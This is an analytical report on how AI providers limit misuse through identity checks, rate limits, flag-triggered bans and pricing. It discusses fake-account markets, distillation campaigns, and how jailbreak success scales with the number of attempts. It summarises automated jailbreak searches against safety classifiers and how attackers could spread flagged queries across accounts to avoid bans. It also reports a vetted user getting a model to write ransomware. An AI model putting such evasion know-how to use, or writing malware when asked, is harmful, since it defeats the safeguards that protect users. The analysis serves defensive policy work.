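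| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, codes from one big seller worked 21% of the time, and codes from another worked over 90% of the time. If a buyer paid the average American price for every attempt and got no refunds, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first seller and less than 30 cents from the second.

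These prices have been low for a long time. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, monitored 27 merchants who sold Twitter accounts in bulk. With Twitter's permission, they bought 121,027 accounts over ten months, typically for $40 per thousand, or four cents each, according to the RCMP, Canada's federal police. In the months they were active, the merchants seem to have registered 10–20% of the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam, and they earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in total.

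A misuser will keep replacing banned accounts as long as each account earns him more than its replacement costs. Phone codes at these prices stop almost nobody. The $5,000 bounty that the ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have extracted from one victim would buy more than 19,000 American phone codes at 26 cents each. The three Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused of copying Claude used about 24,000 accounts for 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. Phone codes for all those accounts would have cost about $6,200 at the same price, which is trivial next to the cost of training a model.

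The Cambridge prices don't apply to accounts that have passed a document and selfie check, and there seems to be no comparable public measurement for those. If such an account cost $100, an invented figure, the same copying campaign would cost $2.4 million, or 15 cents per exchange. A rich laboratory might still pay, but it would have reason to buy fewer accounts and use each one more heavily, which would make them easier to spot. A spammer who earns $20 from each account before losing it would give up, but the price would hardly deter an extortionist who needs one account and hopes to make $50,000.

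A document check therefore works best against people who need many accounts and casual misusers who won't attach their own name to a request. It does little to stop someone who needs only one account and is willing to buy or steal an identity. A well-funded group can also set up a real company with real documents.

Checks earlier in the supply of phone numbers can help, as in Japan and Australia, where the Cambridge team attributes high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. But a provider that accepts numbers from many countries is only as protected as the cheapest country makes it, because sellers will get their numbers there. WhatsApp and Telegram users can see which country a number comes from, so a fake account aimed at Japanese voters needs a Japanese number. A language model's provider has no such help unless it limits which countries' numbers it accepts, and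 then it loses honest users in the countries it excludes.

Someone using a stolen API key avoids the check, because the rightful owner has already passed it. Hardware keys protect the login but not necessarily the programs that connect afterwards. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that requiring a person to touch the key for every request makes automated work impossible, but without that requirement a thief can steal the session. To limit the use of stolen API keys, Anthropic's Defense Access currently allows only those that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will allow none on the developer platform. The two upper tiers already require customers on that platform to turn API keys off.

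Finally, a check can't stop a verified person from asking for something harmful. Anthropic approved Helton within a few days in April and warned him that he still wasn't allowed to write ransomware, the malware that locks a victim's files until they pay. He asked for some anyway, and the model wrote it. He concluded that the vetting wasn't very robust and the prohibition was more of a suggestion. This was one test, under the old single-level programme, by a man who meant no harm, but it shows why a provider has to keep monitoring people after approving them.

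### Whom the checks turn away

Document checks are hardest on people who work under pseudonyms. Many hobbyist jailbreakers have built a reputation under an invented name, and some have reasons to keep it separate from their legal name, such as an employer who would disapprove. To get permission for something they do for fun, they would have to let a company link the two names in its records.

Other people are willing to go through the checks but can't meet the requirements. OpenAI won't admit anyone under 18 to Daybreak, and it doesn't offer the scheme in every region. Mitchell reports that the company is also tightening restrictions on jurisdictions it considers high-risk. Hardware keys may exclude more people. Forrester notes that the keys may be unavailable in some countries, and that people with limited vision or dexterity may struggle to use them. In September Yubico (2026), which makes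 the keys, extended its bundle for OpenAI users to ten more countries, including Egypt, Malaysia and Mexico.

The number of honest testers a check loses depends largely on what it restricts. Organisation verification can restrict access to the model itself. Trusted access schemes mostly restrict access to looser safeguards, so a hobbyist who declines to verify can still attack the public version and report what he finds. Suppose a check on access to the model leaves 70% of the hostile searching, because determined attackers buy identities, but only 30% of the honest reporting. Selectivity is then about 0.43, and the chance that hostile users find a given flaw first rises from 25% to 44%. The same check on access to the looser safeguards would leave nearly all honest testing of the public model in place. These percentages are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend much on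 them.

Checks that keep out honest defenders also help attackers, whatever their effect on jailbreak reports. In *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026), the security architect Alex Goller says that staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, could not use frontier models while responding to a break-in. He thinks Daybreak Blue closes that gap, but it does so only for people who verified their identity before they needed access.

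### The privacy dispute

Many people object more to where the copy of their identity document goes than to showing it. In June 2026 Anthropic announced a privacy policy under which it might ask users for a scan of an identity document, a selfie and a "facial geometry template" (measurements used to recognise a face). If this data is stolen, a user cannot change his face as he could a password. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) notes that users had already criticised how long Persona keeps data and its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

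Anthropic replied that the change affected a small subset of users, whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and that the check would let them appeal instead of losing their accounts. The company says that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems, though its staff can view them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic sets the deletion deadlines and promises not to train models on the data or share it for marketing.

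Keeping passports away from the company that holds a user's conversations answers some of the objections, since a thief would have to break into both companies to connect the passport to the conversations. But Anthropic tells users that it uses the data only to confirm who they are, while its contract lets Persona use the data to improve its fraud prevention. Anthropic will also hand over records when the law requires it to. Most people would find that unremarkable, but a jailbreaker who worries about prosecution may see it as the main risk. The group affected has grown since June, because individuals who apply to the Cyber Verification Program now need a document check too.

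Some users would accept the loss of privacy if they got access in return. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on OpenAI's forum, is by a user who passed Persona's check in August 2025 and still didn't get access, though OpenAI now had his passport details. He complained that OpenAI gave him no meaningful way to challenge this and said he was looking at competitors' models.

### Signs that a check is failing

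Wrongful rejections are easy to miss because providers tend to assume that a rejection means the check worked. Suppose 1,000 honest people and 10 criminals apply. A check that catches eight of the criminals and wrongly rejects only 5% of the honest applicants will reject 58 people, 50 of them honest. When most applicants are honest, even an accurate check can reject mostly honest people, and a provider that doesn't allow appeals won't find out.

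On 19 August 2026, people OpenAI had approved for Daybreak Blue found that they had lost access, and they discussed it in a forum thread called *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. OpenAI blamed a technical fault and told them to verify again, but several failed. One reported that after three rejections the page wouldn't let him start another attempt. Another reported in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that he had used the scheme for more than a month before the second check found him ineligible. OpenAI has since apologised, but it reviews the new applications under its current requirements and support staff can't override the result.

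The users' reports are one-sided, and some of these users may never have qualified. But if a person passes in July and fails in August when nothing about him has changed, either one decision was wrong or the rules changed without his knowing. A provider could look for such errors by running the check on a sample of people it already knows to be honest, with different countries and documents represented, and counting how many fail.

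Automated fraud checks can also reject people because their details resemble someone else's. In *Paid for ChatGPT Plus, but I'm blocked from using Codex*, a paying customer who had done nothing wrong found that OpenAI wouldn't send him a verification code because it had detected suspicious behaviour from phone numbers similar to his. The page told him only to try again later or use a different number. This problem is probably more common among people whose phone company also sells numbers to fraudsters.

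Anthropic says high demand has pushed Red Team reviews past their two-week target. A firm with steady work can wait, but a researcher who has found a flaw that attackers are already using may not be able to. The average wait can hide such cases, so it helps to record how many applicants withdraw or stop replying, and whether small firms wait longer than large ones.

Misuse from verified accounts is the most direct evidence against a check. If a provider bans verified users about as often as unverified ones for the same offences, the check does little to screen out people who misuse the model. But ban rates can mislead, because verified users may do legitimate work that looks like an attack, and staff may watch them more closely or trust them too much. It would be fairer to have reviewers assess a sample from both groups without knowing which users are verified.

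Providers can also learn from the underground market. The Cambridge team found that prices for fake Telegram and WhatsApp accounts rose by an average of 12% and 15% in the month before national elections, probably because demand rose. So a higher price for verified AI accounts could mean that the check has become harder to beat, or only that more people want to beat it. A low price with plenty of stock is less ambiguous. It means that the check is easy to get around, so its full burden falls only on honest applicants.

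## Limiting how much each account can do

Identity checks work best against people who need many accounts, and rate limits determine how many accounts a person needs. A misuser who wants to send a million requests a day needs only one stolen identity if each account can send that many, but a thousand identities if each account is limited to a thousand requests a day.

Providers can cap an account's requests, tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) or flagged attempts. A flagged attempt is a request that a safety classifier blocks or marks as suspicious, and a provider may slow, pause or ban an account that makes too many. Each cap affects different people. Someone searching for a jailbreak can keep his requests short, so a token cap hardly slows him. A company copying the model wants long answers, so it uses up tokens quickly. A programmer who has the model repeatedly reread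 a large project may use as many tokens as that company but should trigger few flags.

### How success rises with attempts

Caps can reduce misuse because many attacks rely on repetition. Language models generate text partly at random, so a request that is refused once may be answered if the user sends it again. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested this with unchanged requests. The success rate was 100% by a crude check that looked only for phrases of refusal, 50% by a stricter automated judge, and 42% by an informal review by hand. Many of the apparent successes were therefore useless answers, but resending the same request still often worked.

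*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) found that success rises predictably as an attacker tries more variations of a request. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) restates this finding as a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts reduces the negative logarithm of the average success rate by the same factor.

A later benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan allows a rough check. It measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. This is related to jailbreaking but not the same. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for Opus 4.5, an earlier Claude model. The last column shows the results expected if every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success.

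| Attempts | Measured success | Success if every attempt were equally likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured curve flattens, probably because some targets are easy to break and others almost impossible, so most of the later attempts are on the hard ones. The power law fits only roughly, because −log(success rate) falls to 0.36 of its previous value with the first tenfold increase in attempts and to 0.42 with the second. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also finds that jailbreak success doesn't follow a clean power law. A provider that has measured 100 attempts therefore can't safely extend the curve to 10,000.

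On these figures, limiting an attacker to ten attempts instead of 100 roughly halves his chance of success, and limiting him to one instead of ten reduces it by 86%. A provider could limit ordinary users to ten flagged requests, though not to ten requests in total.

A cap also can't push the success rate below that of a single attempt. According to WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026), attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. A cap would have made no difference in the coding environment. It could have helped a lot with the graphical interface, but nearly one in five attacks would still have worked on the first attempt.

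Outsiders who want to judge a provider's cap often lack data on how attack success changes with the number of attempts. VentureBeat compared what four companies had published about prompt injection by spring 2026, and only Anthropic had included this data.

### From a cap to a number of accounts

The number of accounts an attacker needs is

total requests / (daily cap × days available)

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which the institute tested against the classifiers protecting Claude and GPT-5. The search took about 660,000 queries and roughly $330 against Anthropic's classifier, and about 800,000 queries and roughly $210 against OpenAI's. In over 3,700 hours of earlier attacks by people, only one had fully succeeded against Anthropic's classifier. The table shows how many accounts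 an attacker would need to finish the 660,000-query search in 30 days.

| Daily cap per account | Accounts needed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 22 |
| 100 | 220 |
| 10 | 2,200 |

If an account needs only a phone code, at the average American price of 26 cents, even the strictest of these caps adds just $572 to the cost of the attack. That cap would also make the model useless for most work.

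Bans for flagged attempts are much harder to get round. As Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) note in the paper on the attack, the search sets off many flags. AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, and says that an ordinary account would probably have been banned. Suppose the classifier flags half of the 660,000 queries and the provider bans an account after 20 flags. The attacker then needs 16,500 accounts. They would cost about $4,300 with phone codes, or $1.65 million if the provider checks documents and a verified account costs $100. (The share flagged, the threshold and the $100 are all invented.)

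Even this protection works only while the attacker is searching for a jailbreak. A finished universal jailbreak works on questions it was never tuned on, and someone who obtains one may need only a few requests. AISI withheld some details of the method for this reason, and says a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with its help.

### The distillation campaigns

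The companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude spread their requests over thousands of accounts. Someone copying Claude can train their own model on Claude's answers, have Claude grade that model's work, and have Claude write tens of thousands of tasks for the model to practise on.

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to the Chinese laboratory MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but even over a single week, the average of roughly 670 exchanges per account would be fewer than 100 a day. A cap low enough to stop this would also stop many programmers. Moonshot's accounts were busier than average, since it used only "hundreds" of them and so must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges on each.

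The laboratories bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Similarities between accounts revealed the campaigns. A single prompt asking Claude to act as a careful data analyst is unremarkable, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. Anthropic then linked the accounts to particular laboratories through network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. A per-account cap can't reveal any of this because it compares each account only with a fixed number.

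Later campaigns were larger, and some sent fewer requests through each account. Anthropic reported in September that Alibaba's campaign had peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each. A cap of 1,000 a day would not have affected the average account. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Moonshot was passing its customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as its own model's. Over ten days it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day.

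Detection didn't prevent the copying. MiniMax had already collected millions of answers when Anthropic caught it, though it hadn't yet released the model it was training. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool. Finding the links between accounts at least lets a provider close thousands together, which disrupts the copying more than closing them one at a time.

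These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and used the February announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three laboratories had replied publicly or answered requests for comment. China's commerce ministry responded that summer, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3. The ministry said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The statement doesn't address Anthropic's account data.

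Other American organisations have made similar accusations. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models, according to The Hacker News. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The advisory gives some support to Anthropic's account, though the US government is a party to the dispute and may have relied partly on the companies' evidence.

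The advisory also says the copiers spread their work across several providers "to avoid single-point detection" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). This limits Anthropic's method, because a provider that links all its own accounts could still see only part of a campaign. That is why the agencies want companies to share what they find.

### What a cap costs honest testers

Testers also need repetition. If a failure occurs with probability p on each request, the chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs this to be at most 0.05, which gives

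n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a failure that happens once in 100,000 requests, that means 300,000 requests. With a cap of 1,000 a day, this takes 300 days with one account and three days with 100. An attacker can buy 100 accounts, but a tester who follows the provider's rules usually has only one. A flat cap can therefore have a selectivity below 1 for rare failures. A hundred testers could also finish in three days by sharing the work, but only if they agreed on what to send.

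Rare failures matter because models have so many users. If people make a million requests of a certain kind each day, a failure rate of one in 100,000 produces about ten failures a day.

The rule also puts an upper limit on the success rate of attacks that have all failed so far. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed an AI assistant that had resisted about 6,000 attempts to hijack it. If the attempts were independent and similar, the true success rate is probably below 3/6,000, or one in 2,000. Willison warned that this record guarantees nothing against somebody with a more sophisticated approach. Checking a repair is just as laborious, because a tester needs three million requests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is now below one in a million.

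Nobody can read 300,000 answers, so the tester needs an automated judge, which will make mistakes. If it wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, the tester gets about 300 false alarms along with, on average, three real failures. The tester can check that many answers by hand, but a judge as crude as the one that looked only for refusal phrases would produce too many false alarms to check.

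Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to learn about rare failures from fewer prompts. They estimate how likely a prompt is to fail each time it is sent, rather than recording only whether it failed. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one in n prompts reaches. They found that −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power law in n, so they fit a line to the ten worst prompts in a small sample and extend it to larger n.

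For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 fails 0.01% of the time and the worst in 1,000 fails 0.1% of the time, so −log Q has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will fail about 0.56% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 2.1%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the single worst prompt, 72% of forecasts were that close. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

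For most of these tests, the researchers calculated failure probabilities directly from the probabilities the model assigned to each word, which takes little compute. An outsider who can't see those probabilities has to sample many answers to each prompt. The researchers used sampling in a smaller experiment, with at least 100 answers per prompt. At 100 answers per prompt, a tester with 100 prompts needs 10,000 requests, which would take ten days under a cap of 1,000 a day. Testing 1,000 prompts would take 100 days.

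The method has other limits for testers. It needs some prompts that fail often enough to measure. If every prompt fails once in 100,000 times, testers who collect 100 answers to each will probably see no failures. The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the sample, but attackers change their prompts in response to what the model does. Finally, the provider learns from a forecast that a bad prompt probably exists, but not which one it is, so somebody still has to find it before the provider can repair the failure.

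### Flat caps, growing caps and bans

A flat cap gives a new account the same limit as one that a customer has used honestly for three years. Many providers prefer to raise the cap as an account builds a record. Suppose the cap starts at 100 requests a day and doubles every month until it reaches 3,200. An honest tester with one account could then send 300,000 requests in about seven months, instead of ten months with a flat cap of 1,000. An attacker with 100 new accounts would need a month to send that many, instead of three days with the flat cap.

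This works only if trust is hard to fake. An attacker can open accounts early and let them age, or buy old ones. According to Anthropic, fraudsters setting up accounts for distillation most often exploited the routes meant for education, security research and start-ups. Many honest testers use the same routes, so tightening them shuts out some of the people the provider most wants to keep. Paying for a higher cap isn't good evidence of honesty either. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* reports that the copiers exploited premium subscriptions and systematically managed their quotas to reduce costs.

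Bans triggered by flagged attempts do the most to slow an automated search, but they fall hardest on people testing safeguards, because a tester's job is to send requests that the classifier ought to flag. Consider a month's use by three invented users:

| User | Requests | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer, flagged by mistake | 5,000 | 15 | 0.3% |
| Hobbyist testing the classifier | 200 | 120 | 60% |
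| Criminal with a working jailbreak | 30 | 1 | 3% |

A ban after ten flags removes the programmer and the hobbyist but leaves the criminal. If the provider instead bans accounts when more than 10% of their requests are flagged, it spares the programmer but still removes the hobbyist. An attacker could stay under that limit by adding harmless requests.

The provider could pause accounts instead. If it stops an account for the rest of the day after 20 flags, the hobbyist can finish his 120 flagged attempts in six days. An attacker who needs 330,000 flagged attempts would take 45 years with one account, but he could finish in a month with 550 accounts because each one works again the next day. He would need 16,500 accounts if the provider banned each one after 20 flags. A pause therefore keeps far more testers but gives up much of the protection, unless the provider also looks for accounts working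 together. The provider could also keep the ban and promise not to apply it to good-faith testers, but it would need a way to recognise them.

### Signs of a badly set limit

Both kinds of mistake leave traces in usage data, though some of the traces have innocent explanations.

| Limit | Signs that it is too loose | Signs that it is too strict |
|---|---|---|
| Flat cap | Many accounts run just below the cap all day with similar prompts | Established users with varied prompts hit the cap in the middle of a task, then leave |
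| Cap that grows with trust | Accounts sit idle until their cap rises, then become very busy | New users hit the starting cap in their first week and don't come back |
| Ban after flagged attempts | Linked accounts each stop just short of the threshold | Many appeals succeed, and the banned accounts had many flags but few harmful answers |

Businesses often send similar prompts all day from automated programs, so this pattern is a stronger sign of copying when the accounts also share payment details or were opened together. According to ExecutiveGov, the American agencies recommend comparing what an account pays with how much it uses, and looking for ordinary accounts that send requests at the rate of a large company. Neither check would catch copiers who send six requests per account per day.

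When flagged attempts fall after a provider introduces bans, attackers may have given up, testers may have left, or somebody may have found a jailbreak that the classifier doesn't flag. To tell these apart, the provider can count the failures outsiders report and have reviewers look for harmful answers in a random sample of unflagged conversations. If outside reports fall by half while harmful answers in the sample stay as common as before, the bans have probably removed more testers than misusers.

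## Using price as a barrier

An attacker can evade a cap by spreading requests over more accounts, but a million requests cost the same from one account as from a thousand. Users also pay for every request, so price weighs most on mass use. Providers set prices mainly to cover their costs and make money, and any effect on misuse is usually incidental. But prices still affect who can afford to attack or test a model.

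Raising the price of access will often drive out testers before thieves, because what people will pay depends on their budget and on how much of the gain they keep. A tester who finds a serious jailbreak mostly protects strangers, who will never pay for the work. Suppose the finding would prevent $50,000 of theft and earn the tester a $500 reward. A thief who hopes to steal that $50,000 can justify spending up to a hundred times as much as the tester on the search.

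### What a charge on email would have done

The classic analysis of this problem is about spam. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a puzzle before each email. Ordinary senders would hardly notice, but spammers would run out of processing time. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be.

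They first assumed that spammers buy their own computers. Each machine costs about $1 a day to run, and spammers want to make another $1 a day in profit from it. If advertisers pay 0.1 cents per email, as they once did, spammers give up only when each machine can send fewer than 2,000 emails a day. To keep them below that number, the puzzle for each email must take about 43 seconds.

Next they assumed that spammers use a million computers infected with viruses. To reduce spam to 1% of legitimate email, the puzzle would have to limit each infected machine to 250 emails a day, which means nearly six minutes of computing per email. To reduce it to 0.1%, the limit would have to be 25 a day.

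Laurie and Clayton looked at about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that a limit of 250 emails a day would have stopped 1.56% of them from sending their normal mail, even though the average honest computer sent only about 60. A looser limit would have stopped 0.62%, after allowing for spammers who buy faster machines. Many people also switch on a computer only shortly before they write, and on an hourly count the two limits would have inconvenienced 13% and 5% of users. A limit of 25 a day would have been below the average for honest computers.

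Honest senders ran into the limit because each had only one computer, while the spammer used a million computers belonging to other people, who paid for the electricity. Laurie and Clayton concluded that such a scheme needs a gap of many orders of magnitude between what honest and hostile users can spend.

A stolen API key likewise lets an attacker use a model without paying the token price. The victim may notice the bill, whereas an infected computer that solved puzzles in the background could have gone undetected for months.

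### What a testing campaign costs

Anthropic's product page for its most capable public model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A request with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens therefore costs 2.4 cents. The table applies that figure to some of the cases discussed under rate limits.

| Task | Requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal using a jailbreak that already works | 30 | $0.72 |
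| Hobbyist trying wordings by hand | 200 | $4.80 |
| Forecasting rare failures from 100 prompts, with 100 answers to each | 10,000 | $240 |
| Having a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests | 300,000 | $7,200 |
| Showing with 95% confidence that a repaired failure is rarer than one in a million | 3,000,000 | $72,000 |

Price is thus hardly a barrier to someone who tests by hand. It matters for exhaustive testing, which may cost much more than the estimate above. Providers usually bill a model's hidden reasoning as output, so if each answer used 5,000 tokens instead of 500, the $7,200 campaign would cost about $61,000. Sending requests in batches for delayed processing can reduce the bill. Anthropic halves the price of its Mythos 5.1 model for batched requests, according to its rate card.

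There is little public data on what academics can spend. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assume, for illustration, that rerunning one paper's experiments costs $50 to $500 in API charges. At 2.4 cents a request, $500 buys about 21,000 requests, which is enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 7,000 requests, but not one that occurs once in 100,000.

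A criminal might need ten million output tokens to write and debug malware that he expects to earn him $5,000 (both figures are invented). Those tokens would cost him $400. To deter him, Anthropic would have to raise its price to 12.5 times its current level, and the $7,200 testing campaign would then cost $90,000.

Price works much better against mass misuse that earns little per victim. Laurie and Clayton describe a small spam business that sends four million emails a day and takes in $200. Having Fable 5.2 write each email separately would cost $96,000 a day. The spammer could still pay a few cents for one good template, or use a cheaper model.

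An attacker's search for a jailbreak can also be much cheaper than the table suggests. The AI Security Institute's 660,000-query search cost about $330, probably because such a search mostly involves checking whether the classifier blocks a request, not getting a full answer. Honest testers can run cheap searches too, but they have to pay for full answers to measure how often a model gives harmful ones.

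### How quickly a price barrier wears away

A price that deters misusers today may not deter them for long. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, quotes the report's example of a PhD-level science test, on which getting 75% of the answers right cost about $0.30 per question in January 2025 and $0.0004 by mid-2026.

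If a task currently costs k times what a misuser can pay, and costs fall 13-fold per year, he can afford it after

ln(k) / ln(13) years

Someone who can pay only a tenth of today's cost needs to wait about 11 months, but the wait varies a lot between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold per year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.23-fold on another. At the slower rate, the same person would wait about two years.

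Testers benefit much less from falling costs because they have to pay for the specific model they are testing, while a fraudster can use the cheapest model that writes a convincing letter. The price of Anthropic's newest Fable model fell by only 20% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, which reduced the cost of the 300,000-request campaign from $9,000 to $7,200.

### Stolen, resold and repackaged access

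Many misusers don't pay the official price. Good data on the price of stolen accounts is scarce, partly because the sellers are often frauds. In 2026, Okta, a company that sells sign-in software, found a vendor who wanted $40 for an account at an AI video service. He claimed it was less likely to be shut down than a hacked account. He had a history of cheating customers, and a criminal forum had banned him.

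Resellers offer more reliable access. Okta found discounts of 70–90% on subscriptions, and one seller charged 5–15% of the official price per token for Claude models. That seller said it pooled accounts holding sign-up bonuses, such as the $100 credit that Amazon gives new cloud customers. A status page it had left exposed listed 881 users. Another seller, with fewer than 1,000 users, claimed to use credits meant for start-ups. Anthropic gives start-ups $25,000 to $100,000 in credits, and Google gives some AI start-ups up to $350,000.

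These were small English-language businesses, and Okta says the Chinese-language market appears to be much larger. Okta sells tools against fake sign-ups, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem, but the sellers published the prices themselves.

At 5–15% of the official price, the $7,200 campaign would cost between $360 and $1,080. A tester who follows the provider's rules can't take this discount, so a buyer who ignores them gets roughly 7 to 20 times as many requests for the same money. But the reseller can read the buyer's prompts, may disappear, and may supply a weaker model than the buyer paid for.

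Other people avoid paying by repackaging free access. Many companies let the public use a model for free on a website or in an app, and some programmers write software that lets other programs use this free access as if it were a paid API. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects of this kind, which draw on 64 services. Of these services, 51 had a permanent free tier, 24 had a free trial and 18 had promotional credits, and some had more than one. Just over half of the projects used the free websites of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT.

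Hou and colleagues searched GitHub, screened about 5,000 candidates with help from an AI coding agent, and checked every accepted project by hand. They also checked 100 of the rejected candidates and found that two should have been accepted. If that rate held for all the rejected candidates, the screening missed about 90 projects.

Of the 513 projects, 93% date from 2026, including 91 from September and 84 from October. Many may have few users, since the median project had one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and the ten most popular had 89% of all the stars. Of 199 projects the researchers could follow for three months after the month of creation, 110 received no further changes. The study counts projects rather than requests, so it can't show how much free access the projects use or what people use it for.

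Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved in the repackaging, such as automated use or passing access on to others. These rules haven't prevented it. If providers respond by cutting their free allowances, hobbyists will lose some of their cheapest legitimate access for testing models.

### Researchers who bought from unofficial sellers

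The best evidence that barriers displace honest work comes from Zhang and colleagues, who studied academic use of shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to a provider's model without documenting where the access comes from. Zhang and colleagues counted a service only if it sold access under its own credentials and bypassed the provider's regional restrictions.

The researchers started with papers accepted at two major AI conferences in 2024, ICLR and ACL. Code was available for 2,113 of these papers, and in 92 of them it used language models through an API. In 21 of those 92, the code sent requests to at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, added any new shadow APIs they found, and repeated the search until they found no more. This gave them 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

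Zhang and colleagues bought access to three of these services, chosen for their popularity, public availability and range of models. They tested eight models on each service, for a total of 24 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model sold by one service. To identify the model behind an endpoint, they sent it a fixed set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting.

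Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed the test because their answers best matched a different model. Another three matched the right model but differed substantially from the official version. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged a genuine endpoint 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

Only some of the mismatches appeared to cheat the buyer. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but one sold as GPT-5-mini looked like the full GPT-5. Two sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like the newer 2.5 version, though one of those services charged about seven times the official price for it.

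The researchers also sent harmful requests through each service, using four known jailbreak techniques, and had an automated judge score the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. These are some of the larger differences:

| Model and test | Official API | Shadow APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one technique, 100 requests | 0.90 | 0.67 to 0.68 on all three |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, same technique, a different 50 requests | 0.95 | About 0.82 on all three |
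| GPT-5-mini, another technique, 100 requests | 0.02 | 0.04 on one |
| GPT-5-mini, same technique, a different 50 requests | 0.01 | 0.05 on one |

The Gemini results are more convincing. In the last row, the shadow API's score is five times the official one, but the gap is only 0.04 on 50 requests, so one or two bad answers could explain it.

A jailbreak test run through a shadow API may therefore provide no evidence about the model named in the paper. Suppose a student reports that a prompt breaks GPT-5, but the service actually sent her requests to GLM-4-9B. OpenAI tries the prompt, finds that GPT-5 refuses, and closes the report. GLM's developer might have been interested in her finding but never hears of it. It is worse for OpenAI if the prompt fails on the substitute but would have worked on GPT-5, because she then has nothing to report and the flaw goes unfixed.

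Confirming that an endpoint runs the right model isn't enough either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test on all three services, yet its accuracy on a medical exam fell from 84% to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. A service could also shorten the user's prompt or add its own instructions, and either change could make a jailbreak succeed or fail.

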